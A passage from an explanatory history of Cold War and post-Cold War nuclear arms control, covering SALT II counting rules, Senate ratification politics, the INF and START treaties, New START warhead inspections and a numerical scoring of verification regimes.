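Nixon and Kissinger may also have misjudged what they were giving up. They expected to stay ahead of the Soviets, just as American officials in 1945 had expected their atomic monopoly to last. Once the Soviets caught up, American silos were in more danger than before.

### Counting by type: SALT II

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on equal limits, including one on MIRVs. These became the basis of SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force. Mayhew and colleagues list the treaty's ceilings, each of which covers a subset of the weapons counted under the one above it.

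| What SALT II counted | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| All strategic delivery vehicles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles of all kinds | 1,200 |
| MIRVed land-based missiles | 820 |

Satellites still couldn't see inside a nose cone, so the negotiators relied on flight tests. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one. The rule also covered launchers, so every silo of a design tested with a MIRVed missile counted as a MIRV launcher. The State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) also counts all the silos in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRV launchers, because launchers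 there for missiles with and without MIRVs looked alike.

This rule could overstate a country's forces, but it removed the need to know what was on each missile. A country lost room under the limit when its different weapons looked alike, so it had a reason to make them easy to tell apart. For example, the Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft built from a bomber design and agreed to give them visible features showing that they could not serve as bombers.

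### From assigned warheads to actual ones

START I, signed in 1991, introduced a limit on warheads. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists allowed each side 6,000 warheads "attributed" to its deployed missiles and bombers. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of those missiles deployed. The American Trident II, for example, counted as eight warheads, so ten of these missiles carrying four warheads each would count as 80, although they held only 40.

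New START, signed in 2010, counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The same ten Tridents would count as 40 under this rule. This gave a more accurate total, but it required inspectors to look at individual missiles.

Bombers did not fit this approach because neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on them, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the parties arbitrarily counted each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry as many as 16 to 20.

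Suppose a country has 60 nuclear bombers and 1,490 warheads on missiles. Because each bomber counts as one warhead, the country declares 1,550, exactly the treaty limit. If each bomber can carry 16 weapons, the full force could deliver 2,450. At 20 weapons each, it could deliver 2,690. The rule therefore lets a country hold extra weapons for its bombers without exceeding the limit. One argument for the rule is that bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack, but the treaty total badly understates what the force could do after some days of preparation.

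| Agreement | What counts | What this makes easy to check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Silos and submarine tubes | Construction visible to satellites | Bombers, mobile missiles and all warheads |
| SALT II | Launchers and bombers; every missile of a type tested with MIRVs counts as MIRVed | Flight tests and visible differences between types | The actual number of warheads on each missile |
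| START I | Deployed missiles and bombers, with warheads assigned by type | A warhead total calculated from the number of missiles and bombers | Actual loads and stored warheads |
| New START | Re-entry vehicles actually on missiles; each bomber as one | The load on a missile that inspectors choose | Weapons for bombers beyond one each, and stored warheads |

Counting actual warheads did constrain Russia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (2019) finds that Russia had to take warheads off some of its missiles after 2016 to meet the warhead limit, even though it had far fewer launchers than the treaty allowed. A launcher limit alone would not have required this.

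Stored warheads remained the largest gap. In March 2019 the United States declared 1,365 deployed warheads under the treaty's rules, out of an estimated military stockpile of 3,800. Russia declared 1,461 out of about 4,350. Both countries could have loaded many of the remaining warheads first onto existing bombers and then onto existing missiles.

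## Bargaining from deadlock to treaty, 1979-1991

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, after their governments had agreed on what to count, but the US Senate never voted on the treaty. By the end of 1983, the two governments had stopped negotiating about nuclear weapons. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and in 1991 they signed START I, the first treaty to make large cuts in their long-range forces.

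### SALT II in the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators doubted Carter's judgement on defence. He had promised to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons and cancelled a new bomber, the B-1. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how his staff looked for a hawkish senator (one who favoured military strength over compromise) whose approval would reassure the others. Henry Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, who hoped to run for president, also came out against it. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions.

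Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4 or 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter resisted in July, conceded part of the increase in October and announced about 4% on 12 December. By then, a dispute over a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba since the missile crisis had delayed the hearings. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan two weeks after Carter's announcement, and he gave up on a vote on the treaty.

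The scholar Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved the treaty in August 1979. That is plausible but hard to confirm. As late as 17 December, Nunn and eighteen other senators wrote to Carter complaining that the United States was falling behind militarily.

Both governments then kept to SALT II's main limits even though the treaty was not in force. President Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, said in 1982 that he would not undercut it if Moscow showed the same restraint. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of the ceilings by putting cruise missiles on another bomber. By then the informal arrangement had lasted beyond the end of 1985, when the treaty would have expired.

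### The dispute over missiles in Europe

SALT II did not limit missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying one, the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. In an interview cited in Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, a former Soviet official recalled that a small group around the defence minister made the decision without expert advice. West European governments feared that the Soviet Union could now threaten them without threatening the United States.

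In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and that the United States would meanwhile negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The plan called for 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II most because of its short flight time. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, called it "a gun pressed to our temple", although American specialists denied that it had the range and accuracy for a surprise attack on the Soviet leadership.

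In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel NATO's planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older missiles of similar range. Under this "zero option", Moscow would have given up missiles it already had in exchange for NATO not deploying new ones. The Soviet Union refused, as some of the officials behind the offer had expected.

During a walk in the Jura mountains in July 1982, the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised.

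| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers in Europe | 75, for cruise missiles | 75, for SS-20s |
| Warheads on each launcher | 4 | 3 |
| Total warheads | 300 | 225 |
| Main concession | No Pershing IIs | Removal of most SS-20s facing Europe, and a limit of 90 in Asia |

Both governments rejected it. Reagan did not want to give up fast missiles while the Soviets kept theirs. On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the American deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

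### Reykjavik, 1986

New talks opened in March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. He and Reagan met in Geneva that November and declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They signed no arms treaty, but Gorbachev learned there that Reagan really did want to abolish nuclear weapons.

The chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had already secretly drafted a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons in three stages. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought Washington would almost certainly refuse. If it accepted, the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than they did and announced it in January 1986. His spokesman Andrei Grachev later wrote that this trapped the Soviet military into supporting deep cuts. The zero option later had a similar effect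 in Washington, since Reagan's officials could hardly reject their own proposal once Moscow accepted it.

Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the transcripts, they agreed in outline to halve their long-range forces within five years, remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and limit each side to 100 such warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev also dropped the old Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. For the following five years, Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles, while Gorbachev proposed eliminating all strategic weapons. At one point both said they would accept abolishing all nuclear weapons.

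The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, some of them based in space. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine testing of space-based defences to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. He saw the defences as insurance against cheating after the missiles were gone, and offered to share them.

Gorbachev had a reason to link arms cuts to limits on SDI, because a missile defense becomes more effective as arsenals shrink. If 4,000 Soviet warheads survived a first strike, a defense that could stop up to 400 would still let 3,600 through. If cuts reduced the survivors to 400, it could stop them all. But nobody knew whether SDI would ever work, and Gorbachev was giving up an agreement on existing weapons to prevent tests of a speculative one. In their last exchange, quoted by the writer Christopher Klein, Gorbachev told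 Reagan he didn't know what more he could have done, and Reagan replied that he could have said yes.

Abolition was probably out of reach whatever they had agreed about laboratories. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the transcripts, carried by History News Network, it would have required "an exceptional level of trust". Most of Reagan's officials and allies opposed the idea, and in February 1987 a visiting American group that included Kissinger told Akhromeyev that Congress would never have ratified it. There is a stronger case that they missed a deal on the missiles in Europe and the 50% cuts, since the two governments later agreed on the missiles and went some way towards the cuts.

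### Separating the issues

After Reykjavik, the Soviet Union still held that all the subjects belonged in one package. In a memorandum of 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for breaking it up. The memorandum, described in records published by the National Security Archive (2019), dealt mainly with American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Yakovlev argued that Moscow had to make a major offer soon if it wanted any agreement with Reagan. The Politburo agreed the next day.

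Gorbachev had also become less afraid of SDI, partly because Soviet scientists told him it was unlikely to work. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just released from internal exile, had publicly urged him to stop letting SDI block other agreements.

In April George Shultz, the US secretary of state, came to Moscow and pressed for the treaty to cover the Oka, a new Soviet missile. The Soviets had tested it only to 400 kilometres, below the 500-kilometre threshold. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed before Akhromeyev joined the meeting, knowing that he opposed the concession. The military was furious, and the defence minister called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the minister.

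In July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban that included the missiles in Asia. In August West Germany offered to give up its own Pershing missiles, which removed another obstacle. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

START, the treaty on long-range weapons, took nearly four more years. In September 1989 Shevardnadze dropped the demand for a prior agreement on missile defence, but said Moscow might leave START if Washington broke the ABM Treaty. The two sides could not agree on how to verify sea-launched cruise missiles, so they moved them into separate declarations. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed START I on 31 July 1991. Two months later, both countries began withdrawing shorter-range weapons without a treaty.

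### Why Moscow accepted inspectors

By 1987 Soviet leaders had less to lose from inspection than when they had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. They now had well over a thousand, plus missiles on submarines, and American satellites had already located the silos. A ban on an entire class of missiles gave them even less to lose, because much of what inspectors would learn concerned weapons that were about to be destroyed.

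Gorbachev also thought an attack was unlikely. In January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to become his foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, that belief raised the maximum openness Moscow could accept. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe large military exercises on its territory, which set a precedent for the INF inspections.

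Washington now began to see the drawbacks of inspection. Savranskaya and Blanton give conflicting accounts of which side first proposed, in March 1987, inspections at any time and place, but in both accounts the Soviets were willing to go further than the Americans. At the Washington summit in December, Akhromeyev offered on-site inspections to count the bombs on each bomber. "We cannot agree to that," Nitze replied. Two months later Shultz told colleagues that they would have to weigh intrusive inspections against America's security. This is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument, because an open democracy began to resist inspection as soon as inspectors might visit its own bases.

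Soviet openness had limits too. Papers for a high-level meeting on 16 October 1987 put the Oka missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans. That range meant Shultz had been right to want the Oka in the treaty, though neither he nor most Soviet officials knew this.

### Explaining the breakthrough

American military pressure helps explain the treaty's terms better than its timing. Without the Pershing IIs, Reagan would have had much less to trade for the SS-20s, and Savranskaya and Blanton find that the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the Pershings. But their deployment led the Soviets to walk out of the talks, and Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought Reagan's belligerence had made Moscow more stubborn. The Soviets also separated SDI from the other issues after they had become less afraid of it.

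Gorbachev's aims better explain the date. He believed the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy, and he promoted people who agreed with him. Economic strain alone cannot explain the change, since the economy had also struggled under his predecessors and destroying missiles costs money. Military thinking had also shifted before he took power. Soviet doctrine called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day in a European war, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not advance even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation poisoning. Older leaders did not let such findings change official policy.

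The political scientist Andrew Kydd emphasises trust. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that a government can reassure a rival with a costly signal, meaning a step that a government planning to exploit the rival would be less willing to risk. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Gorbachev wants lasting cooperation. A leader who does would make a certain concession 80% of the time, and a hostile one 10% of the time. After seeing the concession, Washington should raise its estimate to

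0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

If both kinds of leader were equally likely to make the concession, the estimate would stay at 30%. This is why speeches about peace persuaded few American officials and unequal missile cuts were harder to dismiss.

Some of Gorbachev's biggest concessions to show good faith, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and large unilateral troop cuts, came after the INF Treaty. Two weeks before the signing, Robert Gates, deputy director of the CIA, still predicted that Gorbachev would accept only reductions that protected Soviet advantages. Such concessions therefore explain START I and the end of the Cold War better than they explain the INF Treaty, though the treaty's lopsided cuts were also a concession of this kind.

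Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers an explanation that does not require trust. A government that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. When political upheaval in the rival's capital makes the government less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, but only with close monitoring. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The government gains 10 from a deal if the rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 30 without inspections and 4 with them, because inspectors give early warning. The inspections themselves subtract 2.

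| Chance that the rival will comply | Value of a deal without inspections | Value of a deal with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −26 | −4.6 | No deal |
| 50% | −10 | 1 | Deal with inspections |
| 95% | 8 | 7.3 | Deal without inspections |

Gorbachev's rise moved American beliefs towards the middle row. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and therefore how much verification the treaty needed. In an earlier dissertation with the same title, Vaynman (2014) tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership changes and public unrest both made agreements more likely.

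However, three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and that upheaval produced no agreement. There is also less evidence about Soviet views. Vaynman infers from memoranda about Reagan's political troubles that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether American policy was changing. But Yakovlev simply concluded from the same troubles that time was running out.

Gorbachev's own aims look like the most important cause. He was willing to accept unequal cuts and had the power to remove people who objected. Vaynman's argument best explains why Washington could sign before it trusted him.

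### Hawks, doves and ratification

American politics made it easier for Reagan to respond. Doves, leaders who prefer cooperation, are more eager for arms treaties but find it harder to convince others that a treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues model the problem by giving each politician the value

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources that the politician's country spends on its military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* measures hawkishness. The first term is what remains for other uses, and the second is the benefit of relative military strength. Suppose both countries spend 20%. A president with *g* = 0.8 is content to stay there and will cut only if the rival cuts too. A president with *g* = 0.45 would like to cut to 10% even if the rival stays at 20%. So a senator who cannot judge the rival directly learns something about it from the hawk's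 signature, but little from the dove's.

A dove can still win by persuading a well-informed hawk to endorse the treaty, usually in return for more military spending elsewhere. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium and compare two pairs of agreements.

| Agreement | President | Main concession to hawks | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | New submarines and bombers that he already wanted | 88–2 on each |
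| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | Faster growth in the defence budget | None |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush (Republican) | Very little | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

Four agreements are too few to isolate the effect, especially since relations with Moscow were worse in both Democratic cases. In the wider record, there is also no significant difference in how often Republican and Democratic presidents' treaties win ratification. Still, politicians at the time believed that hawks had an advantage. Nixon urged Gorbachev in 1986 to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a more dovish president. After the Washington summit, Vice President Bush told Gorbachev that a Republican like himself would find it easier than a Democrat to get agreements approved. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to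 5, although Nixon and Kissinger were among its critics.

Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that a dove could succeed on the Soviet side because Gorbachev did not face voters, so he could act on his preferences without first convincing the public. Reagan valued Gorbachev's eagerness for an agreement, and Gorbachev valued Reagan's ability to deliver one. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Egypt and Israel in the 1970s, but two successes do not show that other pairings fail. Although Gorbachev did not have to win an election, he still faced determined opposition from his generals.

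### Choices for a negotiator

Linking issues lets each side trade something it values less for something it values more, but a dispute over one issue can then block agreement on the rest. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) draws on three cases from 1955 to 1966 and recommends separating areas of possible cooperation from other disputes. The INF Treaty supports that advice, but the advice is harder to follow when one issue changes the value of another, as missile defence did at Reykjavik. Shevardnadze addressed this in 1989 by offering to sign the treaty on offensive weapons separately and state in advance what might make Moscow leave it.

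Private channels help negotiators explore concessions, but someone with authority has to commit to the result. Robert Kennedy could speak for the president in 1962, while Nitze and Kvitsinsky were acting only on their own judgement. Keeping concessions secret from one's own side can also cause problems later. Gorbachev settled the Oka concession quickly by excluding Akhromeyev, but then spent six months forcing the military to accept it.

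An interim deal can limit the danger while talks continue, but it may be harder to check than a ban. If each side had kept 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, as the leaders agreed at Reykjavik, factories and training units for those missiles could have stayed open. Under a complete ban, a single SS-20 found anywhere after the deadline would be a violation. The two countries could accept more uncertainty under the INF ban than under a ban on all nuclear weapons, because both kept thousands of other warheads. The treaty also let them build missiles of the same range for ships and aircraft.

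## Building an inspection system

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, and each sent inspectors to check the other's work. START I and New START adapted the INF methods to the harder problem of limiting missiles without banning them. New START allowed 700 missiles and bombers, so an inspector who found a missile had to work out whether it was one of the 700.

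No single method can settle that. A government can lie in a declaration, move missiles between satellite passes or hide extra warheads under a nose cone. The negotiators therefore combined methods with different weaknesses.

### Tracking a missile from factory to scrap

Each treaty began with a baseline declaration of both sides' weapons and their locations. Mayhew and colleagues describe how the INF Treaty's declaration also listed the missile bases and support sites that inspectors could visit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that START I inspectors could visit every declared site once, between 45 and 165 days after the treaty took effect, to check the initial declaration. New START used START I's final data as its baseline and skipped these inspections.

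A government hiding missiles would leave them out of its declaration, so the declaration proves nothing by itself. But it gives inspectors an exact claim to test. If Russia declared 30 missiles at a base and inspectors counted 31, Russia would have to explain the extra one.

Even when the count is correct, the 30 missiles at a base this year may not be the same 30 that were there last year. Serial numbers, which the treaties call unique identifiers, make such swaps detectable. START I required them only on mobile land-based missiles, while New START required them on every long-range missile and heavy bomber. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner marks each weapon using its own technology and may never change the number. Critics pointed out that an owner could put the same number on two missiles.

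Notifications make that trick riskier. Under START I, a government had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving a mobile launcher to another site, and confirm its arrival within 48 hours. If inspectors read a serial number at one base and later found it at another without notice of a move, they would have evidence of a violation.

A cheater would not announce the movements of hidden missiles, so the parties also needed satellites. Both START treaties kept SALT I's ban on interfering with satellites or hiding weapons from them, although ordinary shelters at missile bases remained legal. Seven times a year, START I also let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers and bombers in the open at bases the requesting side chose. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a conservative research institute's critique of the later treaty, quotes a 1991 State Department summary that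 describes this rule.

START I added 12 types of on-site inspection to check what satellites could not see. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) counts only nine because it leaves out three kinds of exhibition at which one side shows the other a weapon's features. Each side could make 28 short-notice inspections a year: 15 to check updated data or visit suspect sites, 10 to count warheads and 3 at sites that had closed. Inspectors might therefore find extra missiles hidden among declared ones, while hiding them elsewhere meant paying for a secret base, where a satellite photograph of even one missile would alert the other side.

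A country might take a missile off the list and secretly store it instead of destroying it. Under START I, inspectors watched the final stages of destroying mobile missiles. Crews also had to cut the last 0.78 metres off each launcher to make it hard to restore.

None of these steps would catch a new missile that went straight from the factory to a hiding place. START I therefore let Americans keep a permanent watch outside the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia. A fence surrounded the plant, and every vehicle big enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through one gate with scales and measuring equipment. The United States had no mobile missiles in service, but it classed its Peacekeeper missile as mobile so that Soviet inspectors could watch a plant in Utah in return. The work was dull, and one American inspector at Votkinsk recalled that months could pass without a missile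 to inspect.

The last method was sharing telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight. These readings reveal its launch weight, how long its engines burn and how many times it manoeuvres to release warheads. SALT II had banned encrypting telemetry when encryption would impede verification, but did not specify which data that covered, so each side decided for its own tests. START I banned encryption for almost all tests and required both sides to exchange recordings of the data. Analysts could then check the number of warheads assigned to each type of missile, which inspecting a single missile could not establish.

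Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Suppose a hidden missile has to get past four checks, each with a 30% chance of exposing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the missile is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Real checks are not fully independent, because a government planning to cheat would try to defeat them all at once. The Congressional Research Service concludes that START I could not have stopped a determined effort to hide some mobile missiles, but that it made such an effort more complicated and more likely to fail.

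### A warhead count, from arrival to result

The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes how inspectors counted the warheads on a missile. Suppose an American team wanted to inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos.

The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming but did not say where it would go. Up to ten inspectors flew to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. The team leader named the base in writing within four hours of landing.

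Within an hour, Russia had to freeze activity at the base. Missiles and containers large enough to hold one could not leave, silo doors had to stay shut, and crews could not begin adding or removing warheads. If fewer than half of the base's deployed missiles were there, the team could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.

Russia had 24 hours to bring the team to the base. The escorts there gave the team a list of the number of warheads on each deployed missile, and the team leader then chose one missile to inspect. Because Russia had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would pick, any false number risked being discovered.

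At the silo, the inspectors used a satellite receiver to confirm they were in the right place. They watched the silo, normally from no more than 50 metres away, while a Russian crew removed the missile's front section, which holds the warheads. The crew could prepare the front section out of sight in a room, but the inspectors could first search that room and then guard or seal its exits.

The crew could put a separate cover over each re-entry vehicle to hide its design. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the rigid ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered shapes from no more than five metres away. If Russia had declared three warheads and an inspector counted four covered shapes, the fourth needed an explanation.

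The object might have been a decoy or ballast, which did not count. In that case, Russia had to satisfy the inspectors that it was not nuclear, and could choose to do so with a neutron detector. The team measured background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile and used the result to calculate a threshold. The team then took two readings within two metres of the object. If their average was no higher than the threshold, the object passed.

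The Heritage Foundation objected that neutron detectors can miss warheads made with highly enriched uranium. The objection is fair because enriched uranium emits far fewer neutrons than plutonium.

Finally, the inspectors checked that no warheads remained in the room, and the two sides recorded the result in a report. The Americans could not use their own cameras, and they could publish what they had learned only if both governments agreed. They had up to 24 more hours to check the base's stored missiles and look inside one launcher that Russia had declared empty.

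### What ten inspections a year can find

Each year, New START allowed each side ten of these visits, called Type One inspections, and eight Type Two inspections at places such as storage depots, repair sites and test ranges. Inspectors could therefore count the warheads on at most ten of the other side's missiles a year.

Suppose that 10 of 100 missiles carry more warheads than declared, and that inspectors pick 10 at random. The first missile has a 90 in 100 chance of being legal. If it is, the second has an 89 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that all ten are legal is

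90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91 ≈ 0.33

so the inspectors have about a 67% chance of finding at least one violation. The table varies both numbers.

| Missiles breaking the rule, out of 100 | 5 inspections | 10 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 42% | 68% |
| 10 | 42% | 67% | 90% |
| 20 | 68% | 90% | 99% |

The chance of catching a violation depends mostly on the share of missiles that break the rule. Ten inspections would still have a 66% chance of finding an illegal missile if there were 40 among 400, but only a 23% chance if there were 10. The chance also rises if the cheating continues. If 10 of 100 missiles are illegal and inspectors check ten at random each year, the chance that they have found at least one is 89% after two years and 96% after three.

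In the earlier example, a 60% chance of detection was enough to deter a cheater who gained 30 if undetected and lost 20 if caught. Ten inspections would therefore deter a country from overloading ten missiles in a hundred, but not from overloading one if it offered the same gain. In practice, overloading one missile would gain a country very little, so American officials have usually asked whether they could detect "militarily significant" violations in time to respond, rather than all violations. The Reagan administration wanted to catch smaller violations too, because tolerating them was politically damaging.

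The inspections were meant to make cheating look risky. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START talks, told senators that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Ten inspections were far too few to determine how many warheads Russia had deployed.

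Real inspections also differed from a random draw because inspectors chose a base first and then one missile there, so a missile at a small base was more likely to be picked than one at a large base. Inspectors could visit no more than two bases a second time in the same year. Visits to bomber bases counted toward the same ten inspections, which left fewer for missiles. Inspectors could not inspect submarines at sea, and the share of missiles that had to be present was lower for submarine bases, at 30%.

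Inspectors could do better than random selection by using satellite images and earlier reports to pick a suspicious base. But a cheating country that understood the rules could put its extra warheads on the missiles that inspectors were least likely to see. More fundamentally, the calculation covers only declared missiles. If Russia had kept ten missiles at a secret site, inspectors could not have chosen them from the list, however many inspections the treaty allowed.

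### The record of New START

Each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020) counts 328 inspections between February 2011 and the spring of 2020, when the pandemic stopped them. That total equals the full 36 a year for nine years plus four in early 2020, so they appear to have used every visit the treaty allowed, including in the years after Russia annexed Crimea.

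Inspections had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, but the two sides had continued to exchange notifications. The total rose from 19,852 by the spring of 2020 to 25,449 by 1 February 2023, which averages nearly six a day over the treaty's first twelve years. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* judged that notifications and satellites had provided adequate verification during the pause. That was reasonable for a short time, since missiles and submarines change slowly. It became less reasonable each year, because neither satellites nor notifications could reveal a false warhead count.

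### Did New START check too little?

When the Senate considered New START in 2010, critics complained that it had dropped much of START I's system.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Types of inspection | 12, including exhibitions | 2, plus exhibitions |
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Time allowed to bring inspectors to a named site | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| What a warhead inspection confirmed | No more warheads than the number assigned to that type of missile | The exact number declared for that missile |
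| New mobile missiles | Counted at the factory gate | 48 hours' notice before they left the factory |
| Flight-test data | Almost every test | Up to five tests a year |
| Destruction of mobile missiles | Inspectors watched the final stages | Inspectors could view the remains of at least half |

The Heritage Foundation argued that checks should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because each hidden warhead then matters more. It worried most about mobile missiles. START I had confined them to small declared areas, so a launcher found anywhere else was suspicious. New START dropped those limits. As evidence of past violations, the critics had a 2005 State Department report that Russia had moved some mobile launchers from their factory to an undeclared area more than 60 miles away without disclosing that they had left. The critics also expected Russia to share test data only on its older missiles,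 and warned that it could show inspectors the same debris twice.

The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the lower number of inspections was misleading. A Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one of the base's data and one of a missile's warheads. Counting each of the ten Type One inspections as two and adding the eight Type Two inspections gives 28, the same as under START I. Inspectors also had fewer sites to cover, with 35 in Russia compared with about 70 across the former Soviet Union under START I. Even if each Type One inspection is counted once, inspectors could visit each site about 0.5 times a year on average, up from 0.4.

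Some of the old measures had also lost their purpose. The parties to START I needed test data to decide how many warheads to assign to each type of missile and to check a limit on the weight a missile could carry. New START had no such weight limit and counted actual warheads, so Robert Gates, the defence secretary, said the United States did not need the data to verify compliance. Russia objected to sharing the data because it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so an equal exchange would have revealed more about Russian forces.

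The longer journey time also mattered less than the critics suggested, because activity at the base had to stop within an hour of inspectors naming the site. A crew that opened a silo to remove warheads after that would have broken the treaty, and a satellite might have photographed them doing it. The complaint about oversized warhead covers was also partly out of date. A START I document from the U.S. Department of Defense describes extra measurements of the cover for the SS-25 missile, based on a demonstration at a Russian base in February 2006.

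The critics were right that without inspectors at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory, nobody could independently count the missiles that came out. The 48-hour notice helped American satellites follow only the missiles that Russia declared. The Bush administration had already agreed to end monitoring at the factory, and Russia refused to restore it. Supporters could fairly say that the danger had shrunk, since Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and American inspectors had spent 15 years counting the force. New START was better than START I at checking the warheads on declared missiles but worse at finding undeclared mobile missiles.

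### Scoring verification

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) tried to compare inspection systems numerically. They scored 31 arms control agreements, drawn from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty of 1992, on observation flights | 36.5 |
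| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

The score combines six features: how many verification methods an agreement has, how much access inspectors get, how automatically inspections begin, how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover, whether the inspectors are independent of the parties, and the agreement's provisions on satellites and other national technical means. The researchers weighted the first two features at 2 each and the next two at 1.5 each. They gave less weight to features they considered part of a treaty's institutional architecture.

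These weights are a judgement, because no record of detected violations shows how much each feature matters. Different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose treaty A scores 0.9 for access and 0.1 for independence, while treaty B scores 0.5 and 0.8. If access has a weight of 2 and independence 0.5, A wins by 0.74 to 0.56. If the weights are equal, B wins by 0.65 to 0.50. The researchers acknowledge the problem by offering an online tool that lets users change the weights. The gap of about two points between START I and New START is therefore too small to settle the argument of 2010. The 38-point gap between New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no agreed verification system, is much harder to attribute to the choice of weights.

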